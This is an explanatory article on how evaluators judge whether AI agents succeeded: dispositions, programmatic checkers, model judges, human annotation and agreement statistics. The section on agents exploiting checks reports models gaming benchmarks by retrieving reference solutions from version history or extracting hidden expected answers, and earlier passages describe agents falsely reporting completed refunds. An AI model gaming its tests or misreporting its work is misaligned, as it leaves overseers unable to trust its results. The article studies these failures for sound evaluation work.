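# Independent adjudication of AI agent outcomes: reference dispositions, adjudicator versions and self-grading

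## What it means to decide whether an agent succeeded

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools in a loop. It reads a request, looks something up or changes something, and uses the result to choose its next step, until it stops. Companies use agents to write code, operate websites and deal with customers. Much of an agent's work is changing files and databases, so its final answer does not settle whether it did the job, and a person or a program has to decide.

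An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the end of its activity. The *trajectory* is the record, in order, of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results during the episode. The *end state* is the condition of the files, database or other environment afterwards. Sources use these terms differently. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic dated January 2026, calls an episode a trial and the end state the outcome. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that operate ordinary software, counts one run of one model under one experimental condition as an episode. The *adjudicator* is whatever assigns the verdict. It may be a *programmatic check* (code that compares the end state or output with a stated condition and makes no model call), a person or panel, a *model judge* (a language model prompted to decide whether the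 episode succeeded), or some combination. In *self-grading*, the adjudicator is the same model that did the work.

### Intention, condition, event and report

Four things are easy to confuse: what the user intended, the success condition an evaluator wrote down, what happened, and the agent's report of what happened.

The user's intention isn't recorded in any database, so evaluators write a condition to stand in for it, and the two can differ. Anthropic gives an example from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of businesses such as an airline and a shop. The model Claude Opus 4.5, asked to book a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the task as written but left the customer better off than the expected solution would have. Whether it succeeded depends partly on whose intention counts, since the airline presumably did not mean to leave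 the loophole open.

The difference between what happened and what the agent reports is easier to measure. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) has 555 tasks built around the customer records of simulated businesses, and grades them by checking the reply, the actions and the resulting data. For the four systems graded both ways, grading the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

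Trajectories can also mislead, because a tool call is only a request. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that tried to resolve a support ticket under the wrong person's name. The system refused and left the data unchanged, and the agent then succeeded with the right name. An adjudicator that counted every attempted call as a completed change would report a violation that never took effect. An adjudicator can also miss a violation that did take effect. In one episode from Banerjee and colleagues, an agent checked out a $15.50 purchase twice. The checks on its reply, its actions and their order all passed. Only the end state showed the duplicate, because the loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

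### Dispositions, and where the reference comes from

A *disposition* is the status that a competent person or rule assigns to an episode. The word comes from law, where it means the outcome by which a court or other authority disposes of a matter, and Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, adopts that sense for decisions about unsettled claims in general. One of Brandes's constructed cases shows why the legal flavour is useful. Three annotators split two to one over whether an item in a dataset should carry the label "medical device". A reviewer applies version 0.4 of the label policy and accepts the label. The label now holds for that release, under that policy, and it does not establish that the product is a regulated medical device. Somebody decided, by some rule, and the decision can be in force and still be wrong. (Brandes also lists ten questions that a record of such a decision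 should answer.)

The *reference disposition* is the verdict that evaluators treat as correct and compare other verdicts against. The term is not settled, and most papers instead say "gold label", "reference label", "native score" or "ground truth". "Ground truth" suggests too much certainty, because the reference is also some adjudicator's verdict.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) is unusually open about this process. Im and a coworker independently labelled 120 customer-service episodes on three questions: whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave them alone. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 episodes and settled those in a meeting, with written reasons.

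When an adjudicator disagrees with a reference that comes from code, the reference is sometimes wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 episodes that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong: in 10.7% of the episodes the checker had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. They could not decide another 3.3% from the released evidence. The sample contained no recorded successes, so it can't show how often the same benchmarks pass a failed episode. The re-examination may also contain errors, since people reviewed only 104 of the episodes and the researchers accepted the shared verdict of two language models for the other 46. The problem is common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found violations of outcome validity,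 roughly whether a pass means the agent did the task, in seven of the ten benchmarks it assessed.

### One refund, five dispositions

In a constructed case, a customer writes, "Please refund order 1042 if it is eligible." The order cost $40. The shop's policy allows one full refund, to the original card, within 30 days of delivery, and requires the agent to verify the customer's identity first. The agent finishes and reports "Refund issued". The adjudicator opens the payment ledger and the tool log.

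| Order arrived | Ledger and tool log | Agent's last message | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days ago | Identity check, then one refund of $40 to the original card | "Refund issued" | Achieved |
| 12 days ago | Refund call returned an error; no refund in the ledger | "Refund issued" | Not achieved |
| 45 days ago | No refund | "This order is past the 30-day limit" | Correctly declined |
| 12 days ago | One refund of $40 to the original card, no identity check | "Refund issued" | Achieved with a rule broken |
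| 12 days ago | Ledger for that day lost | "Refund issued" | Undetermined |

Four of the five dispositions come with the same message, so the message cannot be used to tell them apart. A correct refusal needs a different message. If the agent had left the ledger unchanged for the 45-day-old order but still written "Refund issued", the end state would match that of a correct refusal. The episode would still count as "not achieved", because the customer would be waiting for money that is not coming.

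"Not achieved" can describe several different failures: two refunds, a refund of $400, a refund on order 1024, or a refund on an order that was too old. Im calls the last of these a premature commitment, meaning a change to the data when policy allowed none. Im's scheme assigns one of four labels based on whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred: correct action, missed action, premature commitment or correct refusal. The scheme takes little computation and separates a proper refusal from a failure to act. But it ignores what the change was, so the $400 refund would count as a correct action.

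Refunding a 45-day-old order counts as failure because the customer asked for a refund only if the order was eligible, which makes eligibility part of the goal. Skipping the identity check counts as success with a rule broken, because the check governs how the agent reaches the goal. Evaluators can draw the line between goal and rule elsewhere, and many benchmarks fail an episode for any breach they test for, but evaluators have to draw it before they see the episodes.

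*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined episodes that tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, had scored as successes, and reported that between 27% and 78% of them contained a violation, depending on the model and the domain. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents under test, so the exact figures warrant some caution. Violations also vary greatly in seriousness. In the Claude trajectories that *Willful Disobedience* (2026) analyses, 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. Few customers would notice this, but a refund issued without an identity check could send money to a thief.

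"Undetermined" is the disposition that evaluators most often leave out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sorts claims about agents into supported, contradicted and undecidable, using a deliberately asymmetric rule. One authenticated violation contradicts a claim that every action met a policy, even if other records are missing. Supporting that claim requires evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one conformed. In the refund case, a surviving bank notice of two $40 refunds would be enough for "not achieved", even if the rest of the ledger were lost.

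Treating missing evidence as failure can distort a score badly. Gao took 192 episodes in which agents handled product returns, 187 of them successful, and hid the evidence for half. That left 92 established successes. The success rate is then 47.9% if every hidden case counts as a failure and 97.9% if every one counts as a success. The true rate was 97.4%. An honest report based on the remaining evidence would give the whole range. A plain checker would not have produced that range. When Gao withheld required fields from copies of all 192 episodes, the checker failed every copy.

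### What a bare pass or fail leaves out

If the table had only pass and fail, "achieved" and "correctly declined" would both count as passes, so an agent that refuses everything would pass on every ineligible order. An adjudicator that checks only the ledger would not detect the missing identity check, and the software's default would determine whether the undetermined episode counts as a pass or a fail.

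A single success rate can lead a team to fix the wrong problem. Banerjee and colleagues built 555 tasks, 165 of which carry explicit prohibitions. Across sixteen systems, 91.2% of the attempts at those 165 tasks broke no prohibition, but only 66.8% met every requirement. In nearly three quarters of the failures, therefore, the agent obeyed the prohibitions but missed another requirement. A team that saw only the 66.8% might well add more restrictions, which would not fix most of those failures.

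Coarse verdicts also stop separating good agents from better ones. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored released runs of eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the contest score separates the top ten agents, but all ten tie when the grading gives no extra credit for beating the median human's result. Annotators can reduce this problem by answering several questions per episode. On the annotation form in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), they record separately whether the task was achievable, whether the agent succeeded, whether its route was optimal and whether it caused side effects. Evaluators can always reduce a fuller disposition to a pass or fail later, but they cannot recover the missing detail from a pass or fail alone.

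### Measuring an adjudicator against the reference

Most of the usual statistics need two categories. Suppose evaluators have reference dispositions for 100 refund episodes. They reduce these to achieved or not achieved and count undetermined cases separately. A model judge passes or fails each episode.

| | Reference: achieved | Reference: not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 76 | 12 | 88 |
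| Judge: fail | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of episodes on which the judge and the reference give the same verdict, here (76 + 8)/100 = 0.84. A judge that passed every episode without reading it would score 0.80, only 0.04 lower.

*Cohen's kappa* discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two gave their verdicts independently, each at its own overall pass rate. In the example, $p_e$ = 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.728, and κ = (0.84 − 0.728)/(1 − 0.728) ≈ 0.41. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The judge that passes everything also scores 0.

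Kappa and raw agreement can differ widely. Im's two annotators agreed almost as often on policy compliance (0.742) as on whether the agent was right to change the data (0.750), but the kappas were 0.306 and 0.477. Kappa drops when almost all verdicts fall in one category, because chance agreement is then high. In an extreme case from medicine, one item in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* had 97% raw agreement among eight raters but a kappa of 0.027, using the version for more than two raters. A low kappa on lopsided data is therefore weak evidence of careless rating.

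Neither figure shows how many of the errors were wrongly passed episodes and how many were wrongly failed ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly successful episodes that the judge passes, here 76/80 = 0.95. *Specificity* is the share of truly failed episodes that the judge fails, here 8/20 = 0.40. The 12 failed episodes that the judge passed are *false passes*, and the 4 successful episodes that it failed are *false fails*.

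Papers report false passes as a share of either all episodes or only the failed ones, so those 12 false passes could appear as a rate of 12% or 60%. Im uses shares of all episodes and reports 39.9% false passes and 1.8% false fails for a judge running on the small model gpt-4.1-mini. Since people judged 56.8% of the episodes correct (after weighting), those shares imply a sensitivity of about 0.97 and a specificity of about 0.08, meaning the judge passed more than nine in ten of the failed episodes. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, judging without the policy document, had almost equal shares of false passes and false fails, at 13.1% and 13.2%.

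Raw agreement also depends on the share of episodes that are successes. A judge with the sensitivity and specificity of the worked example agrees with the reference 92% of the time when 95% of episodes are successes, but only 68% when half are. Sensitivity and specificity carry over to a new batch, provided its episodes are about as hard to judge as the old ones.

Some judges return a score instead of a verdict. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Say three successful episodes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two failed ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5, and real judges can come close to that. Im cites a study of 9,876 tau2-bench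 trajectories in which judges reached an AUROC of at most 0.65 when detecting failures.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Evaluators therefore check *calibration* separately. A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed success rates, so that about 90% of the episodes it scores at 0.9 did succeed. If it gives 0.9 to 50 episodes and 35 of them succeeded, the true rate is 0.70 and the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration alone doesn't show that a judge can tell successes from failures. In the batch above, a judge that answered 0.8 for every episode would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

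## Checking the result by program

A programmatic check takes little compute and returns the same verdict every time it runs on the same end state. For the request to refund order 1042, for example, the evaluator saves a copy of the shop's database before the agent starts and writes the condition that the finished database must meet. The agent works on the copy. When it stops, the evaluator saves the resulting database and runs code that checks whether it meets the condition.

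Most of the difficulty lies in writing the condition. One approach is to build a *gold state*: the evaluator writes out a correct series of actions, replays them on a fresh copy of the starting database, and requires the agent's end state to match the result. The other approach is to list separate requirements, all of which must hold:

$$\text{pass} \iff s_T = s^* \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{pass} \iff g_1(s_T) \wedge \dots \wedge g_n(s_T)$$

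Here $s_T$ is the end state, $s^*$ is the gold state, and each $g_j$ is one requirement, such as "the ledger holds exactly one refund on order 1042".

Comparing the result with a gold state detects any stray change in the data the gold state covers, including changes nobody anticipated. But it also fails an agent that reaches a different, equally acceptable state, for example by adding a harmless note to the customer's file. Checking against a list of requirements allows the note, but it misses an extra refund on order 1024 unless some requirement covers other orders.

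Gao applied both kinds of check to the 192 product-return episodes from tau-bench. Gao counted the 187 episodes that met three requirements (the order's status, the items returned and the refund method) as successes. The benchmark's comparison with a gold database passed 177 of them. In the other ten, the agent made the return correctly but failed the wider task. In one, the agent returned a thermostat but left out a change to a separate order for a mouse, so each check was correct for the condition it tested. Gao saved the agent's end state before the benchmark's grader replayed its reference actions, so that both checks examined the same data.

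Code rarely has a single correct end state, so evaluators test how it behaves. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from resolved bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that come with each problem. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes beforehand and should still pass afterwards, to check that the fix broke nothing else. The agent must pass all the tests but sees only the issue and the code, because if it could read the tests, it could write code that did nothing except pass them.

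### Writing the checker twice

A checker can have bugs. One way to catch them is to write a second checker separately and compare the verdicts. Gao did this for 32 episodes in small simulated worlds, and 30 of the episodes ran to completion. The second program read the task specifications, the states before and after, and the log of events, but not the first program's verdicts. The two programs agreed on all 30 completed episodes, with 23 passes, two failures and five unresolved.

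The two checkers did not agree at first. The second required a tool's reply for every action the agent had chosen, but the system logs no reply for refused actions. Fixing this changed the second checker's decision on whether a record was fit to judge for six records, five of which the first checker had passed. Gao then ran the corrected checker on all 32 records. The bug was in the second checker, but the comparison could also have exposed a bug in the first.

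Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, went further and replayed whole episodes. Their agents have to finish a job after a tool call times out. The simulated services run in JavaScript, and a separate Python program replays the recorded actions to reconstruct what each call changed, what it cost and whether the agent had authority for it. The program imports neither the agents' decision rules nor the goal condition from the JavaScript. All 116 episodes in the main experiment passed the replay. They also tested the program on doctored records, with forged completions, altered costs or missing late effects, and it rejected them. A replay can therefore expose an end state that the recorded actions could not have produced, which a checker that reads only the end state would accept.

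Neither method protects against a mistake in the specification. If the shop's policy allows refunds for 30 days and the specification allows 45, two correct programs will both pass a refund on day 40. Zhu and colleagues say that their replay is not independent of the written specification it shares with the first program. Gao found a milder version of the problem. The product-return study had two separately written versions of the three-requirement check, and they agreed on all 192 episodes. A discrepancy elsewhere in the results led Gao to reread every instruction. Three of them also asked for changes to another order, which the agreement between the two versions had not revealed. A second implementation tests only the code, so testing the specification takes a condition that somebody else wrote or a person who rereads the task.

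### Correct work that fails

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench rejected some correct fixes. Three engineers screened each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

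In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required an implementation detail that the task did not. In one problem, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a working fix that uses a different name crashes before the tests begin. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one problem comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that resolved three issues. The agent's instructions describe only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

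The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard. It comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500 even if every unaudited problem is sound. These matter more as models improve, because models solve the sound ones and the faulty ones make up more of what remains. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 96 problems unsolved.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task does not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Passing a problem like that is mainly evidence that the model has seen the published fix.

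OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The top pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

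A wrong answer key has the same effect as a bad test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A formula can take many equivalent forms, so the researchers gave the agents numerical values for the quantities involved, plus some irrelevant ones, and compared the resulting numbers. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 49 of the 50. Its score was lower at first. When the physicists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors in several, and Astra's answer was right in every such case. After the final runs, the researchers also widened the key for two problems whose wording left a convention open.

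These corrections started from disagreements between the agent and the key, so if an agent and a physicist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check. Still, the agent was more reliable than the reference in these cases, even though specialists had written the problems in their own fields.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in six published physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on public exercises and exams, physicists examined 152 cases in which the benchmark had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. The model was at fault in four of them, and the question, the reference or the grader was at fault in the rest. The grader for one benchmark, PHYBench, compares the written form of two expressions. It gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference was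 $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity.

On another benchmark, CritPt, the model's published score was 32.3%. With new reference solutions and a different grader, it scored 82.6% on the 56 of 70 problems that the team audited, before anyone had changed a question. But for four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions the model had failed every time, so the audit gives little evidence of how many wrong answers those benchmarks accept.

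### What the condition leaves out

A check passes anything that its condition does not rule out, such as a duplicate purchase or a skipped identity verification. Adding requirements on the end state catches some of these errors, but not those whose effects leave no trace there. For example, an agent might create a record twice, send the customer two notifications and then delete the duplicate record. The database would look correct, but the customer would still have two messages. A checker needs the history of events to detect the extra message.

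Timing can matter as well. In one of Zhu and colleagues' scenarios, a change reaches the service after the agent's permission to make it has expired. The end state matches the goal exactly, but the replay still records a violation.

Timeouts are harder to check because the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an agent asks a billing service to create an invoice and gets no reply. The service may have done nothing, it may have created the invoice but lost the confirmation, or the request may still be on its way. A check at the deadline can wrongly fail an episode whose invoice appears a minute later, or wrongly pass one in which the agent tried again and a second invoice is about to arrive.

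The replaying checker avoids this problem by following every accepted request to its end, including effects that land after the deadline. This works only because the services are simulated and keep a complete private ledger. Across 37 simulated cases, each of the four recovery strategies under test met the goal by the deadline in 30, but only 28 counted as safe, certified completions. One of the two excluded cases was the change made after permission expired. In the second, the change had taken effect, but the agent could not confirm it with any available query. A company that uses an outside payment provider often has no such ledger and, like the agent, cannot confirm the outcome. The correct disposition is then "undetermined".

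A checker that cannot leave an outcome unresolved can penalise sensible behaviour. Gao ran some episodes in which the agent needed an answer from the requester but got none. In five of the six that ran to completion, the agent asked for clarification, as it should have, and the full check left those five unresolved. A simpler check, which looked only for the finished document, marked all six as failures.

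### Agents that pass by exploiting the check

An agent can also pass by finding the expected answer, or by taking advantage of a weakness in the grader. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call a pass "unearned" when it does not reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They used language models to review 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks. To count an unearned pass as a violation, they required evidence that the agent had bypassed the evaluation or misrepresented its work, that it had done so knowingly, and that this bore on the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro they found the following:

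| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Many of the violations happened because the project's version history still contained the reference solution. The comparison between models is rough, since the runs differed in what the agents could reach, and one exploited pass was enough to count a task as exploited. It also has a selection effect, because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the count. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had exploited 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's exploitation rate was 67%, so most of the fall to 11% is not due to selection.

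When repairing tasks, Luo and colleagues found that a patch could stop the recorded exploit but leave the same information available by another path. They therefore ran fresh agents against each repaired task and reviewed the new passes by the same standard. In the three cases they repaired, no attempt against the final version reached the protected information, but three cases are too few to show how often repairs hold.

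Once evaluators have found such runs, they have to decide how to count them, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

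METR's standard rule counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate therefore varies more than twentyfold with the counting rule, and METR considers none of the three results robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge the model's abilities.

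The standard rule makes sense for a verdict on a single episode, because an agent that took a shortcut didn't do the work. It is less suited to estimating what the model can do, since the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. An exploited run is closer to "undetermined" for that estimate. Discarding those runs gives a wide interval, which fairly reflects how little the remaining runs establish. All three figures also depend on detection, because a run with unnoticed cheating counts as a success under every rule.

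### Tasks without a condition

All of these methods need a condition that can be written down before the agent starts, which limits which tasks get tested. Witkin's critique of the time-horizon work, *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgments. Chandra and colleagues had a similar difficulty collecting physics problems, because some fields have far fewer hard calculations with checkable answers than quantum field theory does. Even where such calculations exist, they come late in research, after somebody has chosen a theory and a question worth asking.

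For many deployed tasks, a program can check only part of the result. For the product returns, checking Gao's three requirements could confirm the order's status, the items and the refund method, but not whether the customer had understood and agreed to the change or whether the agent had said something unfounded. If a manager asks an agent to "tidy up the onboarding guide", a program can confirm that the file still opens and that its links work. Whether the guide is tidier depends on what the manager had in mind, which the manager may not know until they read the new version. For work of this kind, OpenAI points to its GDPval benchmark as an alternative, where professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole, at considerable expense.

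## Adjudication by people

A person has to judge results that a program cannot check, such as the onboarding guide. People also supply many of the reference dispositions that evaluators use to test programs and model judges. But two careful people can judge the same episode differently, and knowing which agent did the work can sway them. A sound procedure measures their disagreement and hides information that might bias them.

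### Labelling every episode twice

For a batch of refund requests, the procedure would run like this:

1. Before anyone reads an episode, the evaluators write a rubric. It defines each disposition, including "undetermined", and settles the borderline cases they can foresee, such as a correct refund without an identity check.
2. They prepare an evidence packet for each episode, containing the request, the policy, the trajectory and the end state. They take out the agent's name and every automated verdict, because an annotator who knows that a checker passed the episode may look less hard for a fault.
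3. Two people label each packet without consulting each other, and note which records support each label.
4. The evaluators calculate agreement from these first labels. Once the two have talked, they will mostly agree even if the rubric is poor.
5. A third person, or a meeting, settles the disagreements under the same rubric and writes down the reason.
6. The evaluators keep both original labels next to the final one, so that others can see which episodes were hard to judge.

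*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed most of these steps. It describes a program that uses an agent's logs to diagnose what happened when the agent took a risky action, such as writing to a protected file. To test the program, the researchers had two annotators independently label 126 cases from frozen packets of logs, using the same codebook. The annotators saw neither the program's diagnoses nor the outcomes the scenario designers expected. The researchers stored the diagnoses before the labelling began, so nobody could adjust them to fit the labels.

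The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.786 on the outcome of each case (such as an attack blocked, an attack carried out, or too little evidence to tell) and 0.739 on which safeguard had worked or failed. A third annotator settled the 22 cases (17.5%) that contained a disagreement. The annotators also listed the connections between events in each case, and their lists had an average overlap of 0.820, where identical lists score 1. The count of 22 probably leaves out some small differences, because the average overlap would have been at least 0.825 if the lists had matched exactly in the other 104 cases.

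### Endpoint committees in clinical trials

Medical researchers worked out much of this procedure for clinical trials, where someone must decide, for example, whether a patient has had a second stroke. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual arrangement. Investigators at the hospital decide first, then send scans, notes or video to a central team of experts, often called an *endpoint committee* or adjudication committee, which decides again. Most trials use the committee's verdict in their analysis. Where possible, the committee does not know which treatment the patient received. US and European drug regulators recommend such committees, and *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* cites their use in over 80% of cardiovascular trials.

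Blinding matters because it tends to keep the errors equal on both sides of a comparison. Say that one agent truly succeeds on 70% of its tasks and another on 50%. If annotators misjudge 15% of the successes and 15% of the failures for both agents, the measured rates are 64% and 50%. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, give the general rule:

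$$\text{measured difference} = \text{true difference} \times (1 - \varphi - \theta)$$

$\varphi$ is the share of failed episodes that the annotators pass, and $\theta$ is the share of successful episodes that they fail. With both at 0.15, a 20-point gap between two agents' success rates shrinks to 14 points, and two equally good agents still tie on average. Evaluators who know the error rates can correct for the shrinkage. Both the shrinkage and the tie depend on $\varphi$ and $\theta$ being the same for both agents. Annotators who know which agent is theirs and grade it more leniently can create a gap between two equal agents.

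The Cochrane review *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) examined whether committees change the results of real trials. It pooled 47 trials with 275,078 patients, and all the outcomes were partly a matter of judgement. For each trial, the reviewers calculated the treatment's effect as an odds ratio, once from the hospital's verdicts and once from the committee's, and divided the first by the second. A result of 1 means both sets of verdicts gave the same effect, and a result below 1 means the hospital's verdicts made the treatment look better. The pooled result was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

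| Hospital assessors | Events the committee judged | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to treatment | Any | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Not blind | Events identified independently of the hospital | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Not blind | Events the hospital had identified | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

On average, the committees made no difference. The hospitals' verdicts on individual patients could still have been wrong, since similar errors in both groups of patients can leave the ratio at 1. The three rows differ by more than chance easily explains (p = 0.03), and the reviewers suggest that committees may matter most when the hospital's assessors know the treatment. Companies that grade their own agents are often in that position. But the most relevant row, in which the committee did not depend on the hospital to find events, contains only two trials.

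Kahan and colleagues advise against sending a committee only the suspected events, unless the threshold for suspicion is extremely low. The equivalent practice for agents would be to have people review only the episodes that a program has passed. The reviewers would correct some false passes, but they could not correct the program's false failures because they would never see them. If the program wrongly fails 10% of the successes, and the reviewers wrongly fail 5% of the successes they see, 14.5% of all successes end up as failures.

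A committee may also reject a true event because the hospital cannot supply enough documents to confirm it, according to *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*. In the PARAGON-HF trial, the result was borderline on the committee's verdicts and nominally positive on the hospitals' own reports. In a rubric for agents, an "undetermined" disposition keeps a run from being graded as a failure just because a log is missing.

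### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two annotators can agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake. Suppose that each of them wrongly passes 100 of 1,000 failed episodes. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 180 episodes and both be wrong on about 10. A third annotator who is equally reliable then settles the 180 and gets 18 of them wrong, which leaves 28 false passes. Kahan and colleagues make the same calculation for three assessors who vote:

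$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If instead the two annotators make exactly the same errors, they never disagree, nothing goes to the third annotator, and all 100 false passes remain. The pair with perfect agreement ends up with more than three times as many errors. Shared errors are a danger when everyone works from one rubric, just as when two checkers share one specification. Adding people does not prevent them, and Kahan and colleagues found little benefit from more than three assessors in general. A better test is to send the third annotator a random sample of the episodes on which the first two agreed.

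A referral rate is even less like an error rate. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three agents carry out 62 tasks each. Two model judges scored the qualities that code could not check, and experts examined the cases that the judges left unsettled. Of 484 paired assessments, 236 (48.8%) went to the experts. Only 35 of these came with a proposed correction, and the other 201 needed a review. Tian and colleagues warn that a referral does not mean the judges were wrong.

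The remaining 248 pairs needed no referral, but they could still be wrong. Two models can make the same error, just as two people can, or rely on the same faulty reference. Checks before scoring found faults in the reference information for 35 of the 186 records and in the evidence for 28, and the team fixed these before accepting any scores. The experts' adjustments were small overall, but they cut the second-placed agent's lead over the third from 1.83 points to 0.76 on a 100-point scale.

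Agreement also depends on which cases the annotators see. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, tested agents that turn an engineer's written brief into an exact specification, which software then uses to work out where a part needs material. Wang judged 41 contested outputs, and Yang judged them again without knowing Wang's decisions or which model or tools had produced each output. They agreed on 33, with a kappa of 0.60. Including easy cases would presumably have raised both figures.

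The two adjudicators disagreed on eight outputs, and the published scores follow Wang's verdict on those. Eight is large relative to the main finding, that geometry tools raised one model's correct responses from 37 to 44 out of 50, although the disputed outputs may not all belong to that comparison. Wang alone judged the later conditions, and knew which condition each output came from. Both adjudicators also wrote the paper, and they state that their judgements are not independent ground truth. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two models tested, drafted the reference specifications, which Wang then reviewed. An outside adjudicator would have had no stake in the result, but might have known less about the engineering.

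### Judgement by the people who own the work

The main reason to ask the people who will use or maintain the work is that they have that kind of expertise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

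The usual alternative is blind peer review, which is noisy. When two committees at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS assessed the same papers, they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. The original authors had spent months on their questions, so they could judge the details better than a reviewer with a few hours.

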